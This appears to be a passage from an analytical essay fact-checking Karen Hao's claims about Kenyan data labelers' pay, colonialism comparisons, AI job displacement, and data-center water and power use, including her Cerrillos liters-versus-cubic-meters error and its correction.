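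OpenAI and Sama disputed parts of this. Sama told Perrigo that employees could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups. Perrigo's sources said the sessions were rare and unhelpful, and Okinyi recalled counselors asking him how his day had been. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood workers could refuse assignments without penalty. It told The Wall Street Journal that people should do such work "humanely and willingly". Whatever the contract said, it is hard to establish that the workers were willing, because at first they didn't know who the client was, and Kairu had joined Sama six months before the project started, on a promise of training and a career.

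### What they earned

On Democracy Now!, Hao said that workers like these get "a few bucks an hour, if at all". Here are the figures from 2023:

| Source | Hourly pay |
| --- | --- |
| Perrigo, from payslips and interviews | $1.32 to $2 after tax |
| Sama's reply to Perrigo | $1.46 to $3.74 after tax |
| Hao's reporting in The Wall Street Journal | about $1.50 to $3.75 |

"A few bucks" is therefore fair, though slightly too high for the most junior workers. "If at all" doesn't fit the Kenyan project, since neither investigation found that Sama left people unpaid. Hao may have been thinking of online platforms that pay by the task, like those used by a refugee in Colombia she profiles in the book. She made a bigger mistake on The Intercept, where she said that workers in Kenya and Venezuela see "only a couple dollars a day". Even at the lowest rate Perrigo found, a nine-hour shift in Nairobi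 paid almost $12.

Perrigo noted that the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. His lowest figure for the workers' pay is below that, but the gap is smaller than it looks because his figure is take-home pay and a legal minimum normally applies before tax. The $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama is more revealing. Sama said the money also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. OpenAI said it hadn't known how little of it reached the workers.

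The project ended early because of a dispute over images, not pay. In February 2022 Sama began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI, some of them illegal, and it later canceled all its work for the company, including the text labeling. Sama said OpenAI had added the illegal categories after work started, while OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse. Most of the labelers moved to jobs without the $70 monthly bonus for explicit material, and others lost their jobs. One worker told Perrigo that when managers said Sama no longer wanted to expose them to such content, the workers replied that the job was "a way to provide for our families".

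### From a pay gap to an empire

Hao told Democracy Now! that there was "no real philosophy" behind paying these workers a couple of dollars while AI researchers get million-dollar packages "simply because they sit in Silicon Valley", and called this "the logic of empire". She told Hendrix that the reason for the gap is "purely ideological", because empires rest on a belief that some people are superior and may rule the rest.

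A more ordinary explanation for wages of $1.50 an hour is the labor market, which can produce them even if employers don't believe anyone is inferior. Hao herself gave this explanation in 2023 when asked why OpenAI's work had gone to Kenya. She said that the country had low wages, high unemployment, good internet connections and educated people who spoke English. Rich companies compete for the few people who can train a leading AI model, while many more people can read a passage and label it. BigDATAwire cites a 2018 BBC estimate that about 75 percent of Sama's Kenyan workers lived in Kibera, a Nairobi slum with an unemployment rate of 50 percent.

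But the market explains only how little OpenAI could pay. Perrigo's figures put a junior labeler's salary and bonus at about $240 a month. Doubling that for three dozen people over the project's roughly five months would have cost about $43,000. Microsoft had given OpenAI $1 billion in 2019, so it could easily have afforded decent pay and proper therapy. OpenAI chose a supplier, left the workers' welfare to it, and apparently didn't ask where the $12.50 went. That was a serious failing, and it is reasonable to call it "exploitation".

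Hao's comparison to empire requires OpenAI to have had a kind of power that an ordinary customer of an outsourcing firm doesn't have. OpenAI couldn't tax Kenyans, make their laws or force them to take the job. Okinyi and his former team leader helped start a union, which had over 150 members from several companies by July 2023, and together with Kairu they petitioned Kenya's parliament to regulate the industry. Hao pointed out that Kenyans speak English because Britain colonized them, so the history does matter. Her argument fits best with what Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, called neocolonialism in the 1960s, in which outsiders direct the economy of a formally independent country. One contract for three dozen people can't show that outsiders direct Kenya's economy. Hao would need evidence of the industry's importance to that economy and its influence on Kenya's laws, and she offered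 little of either on the tour.

In his review for Transformer, Shakeel Hashim thought Hao was at her best on the Kenyan workers, calling her portraits of them vivid. He agreed that AI involves many exploitative practices but objected to her comparing them to slavery and colonialism, which he said "risks trivializing very dark portions of our history". Kenya's history partly supports his objection. During the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s, Britain held tens of thousands of Kenyans in camps and tortured many of them, and in 2013 it agreed to compensate more than 5,000 survivors. Hao concedes the difference in her sentence about overt violence, but listeners hear the word "empire" far more often than that sentence.

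Deck (2025), in *The True Threat of OpenAI*, a review for The Nation, called the colonial comparison "compellingly argued" and complained only that Hao often pushes it into the background to return to office intrigue in San Francisco. Hao defended the comparison on NPR in June 2026 (Michigan Public, *AI development is driving economic inequality, says tech critic Karen Hao*, 2026). She said the harm was not just an intellectual exercise, because people near new data centers were already protesting about it. When companies used public knowledge in the past, she said, the economic pie grew for everyone, but AI is "shrinking the economic pie for most people". She seems to mean that most people's slices are shrinking, since she also said that the country was about to produce its first trillionaire. This complaint about inequality doesn't depend on the colonial comparison.

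Pope Leo XIV has become Hao's most prominent ally. He published an encyclical on AI in May 2026, and in August he told a group of Catholic legislators to be vigilant "lest innovation become another vehicle for ideological or economic colonialism". *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he was worried about poorer countries coming to depend on richer ones for the technology, and about companies putting system optimization above workers' dignity. Hao says that what the Pope describes as a risk is already happening. His support doesn't add evidence, but it could bring her argument to people who wouldn't read her book. Hao finds it "fascinating" that the warning comes from the head of an old religion, given how central religion was to the old empires.

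### Replacing workers or helping them

Hao thinks the low-paid workers who prepare the data are only the first to suffer, and that OpenAI intends to replace most other workers too. She cites the company's definition of AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. On Democracy Now!, she asked, "What is economically valuable work but the things that people do to get paid?" The definition describes what a machine can do rather than what employers will do with it, but a company that builds such a machine to sell should expect that customers may use it to cut staff. Her reliance on this definition is also hard to reconcile with her claim that AGI has no real meaning.

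Hao takes her alternative from *Power and Progress*, a book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. In her summary, new technology replaces workers when the people in charge choose to design and sell it that way, and they could choose otherwise. A tool for doctors can improve cancer diagnoses, and a tool for teachers can do more for children than an AI tutor that replaces them. She wants governments to push companies toward such tools.

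Designers of earlier machines often decided whether a machine would help workers or replace them. That is harder with a general-purpose model, because the same chatbot can help a senior lawyer write a brief and lead her firm to decide it needs fewer junior lawyers. Hao worried about this, and said that new graduates were struggling because employers had stopped hiring at entry level. Rules about design wouldn't help them much, but rules about hiring, or taxes that make it cheaper to keep workers, might do more.

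Hashim also disputed Hao's claim that technological revolutions tend to reverse progress "for people out of power". He replied that technology has, over time, raised life expectancy, cut child mortality and improved living standards in all parts of society. He is right about the long run, and Acemoglu and Johnson don't dispute it. They argue that ordinary people shared in the gains only after winning enough power to demand a share, which took generations in industrial Britain. Hao's wording is more sweeping than theirs. Hashim also found her comparison with the cotton gin distasteful, but the two economists also use it to show that a machine can raise output while making life worse for the people who do the work.

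In June 2025 Hao said people were already losing their jobs to AI, "not necessarily because the technology itself is really capable" of replacing them but because executives thought it was. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), published that October, supported her. It tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. A typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agents got the same instructions and files as the professionals, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agents' work as at least as good. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects.

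Some of the researchers worked for Scale AI, a data annotation company, so people in the industry can publish results that are inconvenient for it. They also noted that models were already close to human performance on shorter tasks, such as writing and web searches. An employer might therefore have needed fewer people even in 2025, without an agent that could finish a whole project.

By November 2026, Anthropic had reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the same index, about sixteen times the best result of thirteen months earlier. An executive who replaces a freelance designer with AI today may be right about what it can do, so Hao's explanation from 2025 covers fewer cases than it did. However, the index leaves out physical work and projects that require dealing with other people, and Fable 5.2 still failed on more than half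 of the projects that were included.

She still has a point about executives who expect too much. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads didn't keep pace either. Writing code is only part of making a product, and a company that cut its staff based on the 180 percent figure would probably regret it. Neither study counted layoffs, so neither shows how many were mistakes.

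Hao has adjusted her account a little. On The Intercept, she said job losses were "sometimes driven by AI". On NPR, she said data annotation had become one of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States, and that lawyers, doctors and scientists were doing it, many after AI-related layoffs in their own fields. If so, the work she first described as sent from rich countries to poor ones now also goes to Americans with advanced degrees. That would mean who gains and who loses depends less on geography than the word "colonialism" suggests.

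## Water and electricity, and the Cerrillos correction

Hao used data centers, which depend on local water and power, to make her comparison with empires concrete. Her account of Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in greater Santiago, Chile, was her most detailed example and contained her biggest factual error. She said on air that Google's planned data center would have used a thousand times as much water as the community, but its maximum use would have been about the same as that of the community's households.

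### Google's plan for Cerrillos

Chile's dictatorship privatized most of the country's water, Hao told Democracy Now!, but Cerrillos happened to keep a public supply, which also serves the rest of the country in emergencies. Google proposed its data center there in 2019, nine years into a severe drought. According to the book, a local water group called MOSACAT read the 347-page filing and found that the center could use 169 liters of water a second for cooling. Activists knocked on doors and handed out flyers. They told Hao they believed Google would pay its taxes where its offices were registered, so Cerrillos would get nothing in return. Google's California headquarters eventually noticed and, by Hao's account, sent people who spoke only English.

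The residents had good reason to be suspicious. The Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), the environmental court that later heard the case, described how regulators had approved the project. In August 2019 the environmental agency rejected a request for public consultation because it had come too late. On January 31, 2020, the national water authority objected that Google's modeling predicted a 60-centimeter fall in well levels and that the company had not ruled out serious harm to the aquifer. The environmental agency asked for clarification, and a week later the water authority replied that the effects seemed to be nil because the water rights behind the project had probably been in use already. In the same letter it called the company's information deficient. Google got its permit on February 24.

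Hao told Hendrix that Google wanted to tap the community's public water source, but the plan was to pump raw groundwater from three wells on the site, under rights the company already held. Neighbors still had cause to worry, because the water authority expected levels in other people's wells to fall. Hao said on Democracy Now! that residents saw "no checks" on what the center could extract. The permit did require monthly monitoring, and corrective measures if levels fell further than predicted, though the court later held that these measures could not replace a proper assessment.

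In February 2022 the company told regulators that it would switch to air cooling and stop using the wells. The municipality and 13 of the 14 residents who had gone to court then withdrew, according to Climate Case Chart, a database of climate litigation. One resident, Claudia Fuentes Lizama, continued the case. On February 26, 2024, the court annulled part of the permit and suspended the rest until regulators considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. The court found that nobody had properly ruled out serious harm, not that the center would drain the aquifer.

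That September Google halted the $200 million project and said "a new process will start from scratch", according to the Associated Press article *Google to pause plans for big data center in Chile over water* (2024). Reuters reported that the company would reapply to build an air-cooled center on the same site.

Hao recorded her Democracy Now! interview eight months later. She said the activists had blocked the project for four to five years, which was fair. But she didn't mention that Google had given up on water cooling, so listeners would have assumed the aquifer was still at risk.

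### The factor of a thousand

The error goes back to a freedom of information request to SMAPA, the municipal water utility, for the number of liters households in Cerrillos had used. SMAPA's answer for 2019 was 5,097,946.72, but that figure was in cubic meters, each of which is 1,000 liters. Google's 169 liters a second comes to 5,329,584,000 liters a year. Dividing that by SMAPA's figure as if it were in liters gives 1,045, which is 1,000 times too high.

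| Unit assumed | Household use in 2019 | Per person per day | Data center's maximum compared with households |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liters | 5,097,946 liters | 0.16 liters | 1,045 times |
| Cubic meters | 5,097,946,720 liters | 159 liters | 1.045 times |

Nobody could live on 0.16 liters a day, less than a glass of water for drinking, cooking, washing and flushing combined. In the same chapter, Hao wrote that a Google data center planned for Uruguay would use two million gallons a day, as much as 55,000 people. The maximum in Cerrillos was a little under twice that, yet by her ratio it equaled the use of about 90 million people, more than four times the population of Chile.

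Andy Masley caught the mistake in a November 2025 critique of the book, six months after its publication. He calculated the water use per person and guessed that Hao had mixed up liters and cubic meters (Masley, 2025). Masley runs an organization in Washington for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and wrote a popular post called "The AI Water Issue Is Fake". He told WIRED (2025) that he was no expert, "just some guy" interested in how the media covered the subject.

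Hao replied to Masley in the comments that the figure had seemed strange to her before publication too. Her collaborator, a Chilean journalist, had asked SMAPA whether the units were wrong and never got a reply. They then asked Chilean journalists and organizations that had followed the story, who backed the number. Hao had asked the right question, but people who knew the campaign well were in no position to settle it. She could have settled it by dividing the figure by the population.

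On December 17, Hao (2025) published a correction, thanked Masley and took "full responsibility". She said the document had given the wrong unit. But in the text she had earlier posted for Masley, "liters" appears only in the original question, which SMAPA had copied above its table. According to the book's corrected sentence, the center "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". The next day, Masley praised her for being direct and for fixing the two main problems he had found.

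Interviews are harder to correct than a book. In Democracy Now!'s transcript of June 4, 2025, Hao says that Google proposed to use "a thousand times more freshwater than that community used annually", and there is no editor's note. That sentence is missing from the rebroadcast of January 1, 2026, and the transcript doesn't mark or explain the cut at that point. Amy Goodman's next remark, "And it would be free," now follows a sentence about where Google wanted to build instead of the one about water. The rebroadcast's introduction still refers to "attempts to take massive amounts of freshwater from communities in Chile", and the corrected number is large enough to justify that description.

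### How much would the center really have used?

Masley also objected to the 169 liters. He argues that companies request enough water for the hottest days with every server running, so they actually use much less than their permits allow. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, had permission to draw about the same maximum and used roughly 20 percent of it. He therefore expected the Cerrillos data center to use around a million gallons a day, not four million. He estimated that this was about 22 percent of the town's use, or 3 percent of the demand on the wider municipal system, which serves some 650,000 people. He made an error in converting the daily amount to a yearly one, but correcting it changes the results little. A million gallons a day would be about 27 percent of what the households used and 2.6 percent of the demand on the wider system.

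Hao refuses to apply any discount. She says there is no scientific consensus on how large it should be, so picking one for a center that doesn't exist would be speculation. She adds that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Aragon, Spain, when it cited climate change in seeking a 48 percent increase for three existing data centers.

Masley is right that the maximum is a poor guide to normal use, though one site in Oregon is weak evidence for a forecast. According to WIRED, the Google data center that used the most water in 2024, in Iowa, consumed about 2.7 million gallons a day, and most of the others used far less. The Cerrillos center would have had to use over 40 percent more than the Iowa center to reach its maximum all year. If it had used the same amount as the Iowa center, it would have consumed about 73 percent as much water as the town's households.

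Hao's "could use" is therefore accurate, but readers would understand it better if she said the figure is a maximum. Regulators were right to start from the maximum, because the court required them to assess a vulnerable aquifer under the worst conditions, including a hot year in which the data center uses all the water it is allowed.

The court was worried about the water table, and neither ratio measures the effect on it. The center would not have bought its water from the municipal system, so its share of that system's sales can't show how far the water table would have dropped. The comparison with household use has the same limitation, though it helps readers picture the amount. Chile had restricted new extraction from this aquifer since 2005 and had declared it closed to new water rights by the time it approved the project. Even a modest new use can be a problem in such an aquifer, and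 the authorities never established whether this use was new.

### Water taken and water used up

Hao's second correction concerns an estimate of global water use. The book had cited researchers at the University of California, Riverside, for the claim that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Their study, *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, gives that figure for withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a source. Consumption is the part that doesn't go back, mostly because it evaporates. In the next sentence, the study estimates consumption at 100 to 158 billion gallons, about a tenth as much.

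The gap is so wide because the study covers both the data centers and the power plants that supply them. Many power plants take in huge amounts of river water for cooling and return most of it, usually warmer. That water doesn't need to be drinkable. Hao's original paragraph introduced the estimate with a remark about "potable—yes, potable—water", but Masley calculated from the study's figures that only about 3 percent of the total would be drinking water used in data centers.

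In the new paragraph, Hao replaces "consume" with "use", says the water is "predominantly" fresh, and explains that some of it goes to generating electricity. All of that is correct, but she still leaves out the consumption estimate, and many readers will take "use" to mean "use up". Jonathan Koomey, who researches the energy use of computers, told WIRED he increasingly thinks water used at power plants shouldn't count toward a data center's total, because people seldom count it for other industries.

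Some of Masley's supporters have since exaggerated in the other direction. He appeared on a Carnegie Endowment podcast in July 2026, and the description of his episode included the claim that Hao's book "overestimated AI's water use by one thousand times". The thousandfold error applied only to one proposed building. Her global figure was about ten times too high as an estimate of consumption, but correct as an estimate of withdrawal.

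### Stressed places

On Democracy Now!, Hao said data centers "cannot" use anything but fresh water, and that most of the time they draw it from the public drinking supply. Many do use fresh water, because salty or dirty water damages the equipment. But WIRED reports that Amazon, Meta and Apple increasingly use treated municipal wastewater. A data center can also do without water cooling, as Google's revised plan for Cerrillos shows.

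She then cited a Bloomberg analysis that two-thirds of new data centers are going into water-scarce areas, and concluded that "they're being placed in communities that do not have access to freshwater". That conclusion doesn't follow, because water stress compares how much water people take with how much is available, and a place can be under high stress while every tap works. A company that needs fresh water would also have little reason to build where there isn't any.

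Phoenix, for example, is water-stressed and has many data centers. Masley cites an estimate that data centers in surrounding Maricopa County would use 905 million gallons in 2025, or 0.12 percent of the county's water, while its golf courses use 29 billion. The cochairs of the AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group, made a similar comparison, writing that data centers use less water than America's golf courses.

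That is a fair answer to someone who thinks AI is draining Arizona, but it is less useful to a town with one aquifer. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, told WIRED that water for AI was not a nationwide crisis in the near term, but that building in places already under stress would be "a big problem". Masley's comparisons also sometimes overlook local supply. The book reports that Microsoft's data centers in Iowa took 6 percent of a water district's supply in one month while OpenAI was training GPT-4 there. Masley replied that about 70 acres of corn would use the same amount. But Iowa's corn is mostly rain-fed, while the district had to supply the data centers' water.

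### California, Memphis and natural gas

Hao took her main figure on power from the consulting firm McKinsey. She told Democracy Now! that within five years AI would require adding two to six times California's annual energy consumption to the world's grids, mostly from fossil fuels. She repeated the range to Drilled, a climate news outlet, and called it "insane".

The range seems to come from McKinsey's 2025 scenarios, in which AI data centers add between 78 and 205 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. California's electricity use averages about 32 gigawatts, so the arithmetic is correct. But Hao should have said "electricity", because California's cars, factories and furnaces use far more energy than its grid delivers. Data centers also don't always run at full capacity. The claim is a reasonable summary of an uncertain forecast, whose high end is nearly three times its low end.

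Hao's claims about Memphis were better supported. Elon Musk's company xAI built a supercomputer there, called Colossus, to train its chatbot, Grok. Hao said "around 35 unlicensed methane gas turbines" powered it and put thousands of tons of pollutants into the air of a community that had long breathed dirty air. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, had counted 35 in aerial photographs that spring. It estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, so "thousands" is at the top of the range. xAI had no air permits for them and relied on an exemption for temporary equipment. The county permitted 15 turbines in July 2025, a few weeks after the interview. Hao's remark, still in the present tense, was a year out of date when Democracy Now! broadcast it again in July 2026.

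Altman has partly confirmed Hao's point about fossil fuels. He told the Senate in May 2025 that the short-term answer to AI's demand for power "probably looks like more natural gas", with nuclear fission and fusion to follow. Hao worries that the promise of nuclear power makes people think the problem is solved. She said some AI researchers had told her as much, and that companies were lobbying governments to loosen the rules for building reactors.

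### A fifteenth of a teaspoon

Altman gave his best-known answer on water a few days after Hao's June broadcast, in a blog post quoted by Willison (2025). He wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, as much as an oven uses in a little over a second, and 0.000085 gallons of water, or "roughly one fifteenth of a teaspoon".

In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomed Altman's figure as a real number, several orders of magnitude below most estimates in circulation, but said much was missing. Altman didn't define an average query or say whether the figure included the energy used to train the model. Still, asking ChatGPT for a recipe probably uses too little energy to feel guilty about.

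The figure of 0.34 watt-hours per prompt is much less useful for explaining why OpenAI needs so much power. In July 2025 the company said people were sending ChatGPT 2.5 billion prompts a day. At that rate, the prompts would use about 35 megawatts on average. OpenAI's Stargate project aims for 10 gigawatts, nearly 300 times as much. Training, heavier kinds of use and expected growth must account for nearly all of the difference, and the average for a single question includes none of them.

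During a visit to India in February 2026, Altman dismissed the worries about water as fake and said OpenAI's data centers no longer used evaporative cooling, but he agreed that people could fairly be concerned about AI's total energy use. A data center that stops evaporating water usually needs more electricity to stay cool. Google's new design for Cerrillos would spare the aquifer but put more load on Chile's grid.

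A town deciding whether to accept a data center needs to know how much water it will take from a particular source in a hot, dry month. Companies have often kept that number secret. A city in Oregon fought a newspaper in court for months to avoid revealing how much water Google used there, calling it a trade secret. In Uruguay, the environment ministry withheld the figures for Google's planned center until the researcher Daniel Pena sued and won in March 2023. The public learned of the two million gallons a day through his lawsuit, shortly before much of Montevideo began getting salty water from its taps. By the end of the year, Google had switched to a design that needed no water for cooling and cut the planned center to a third of its size.
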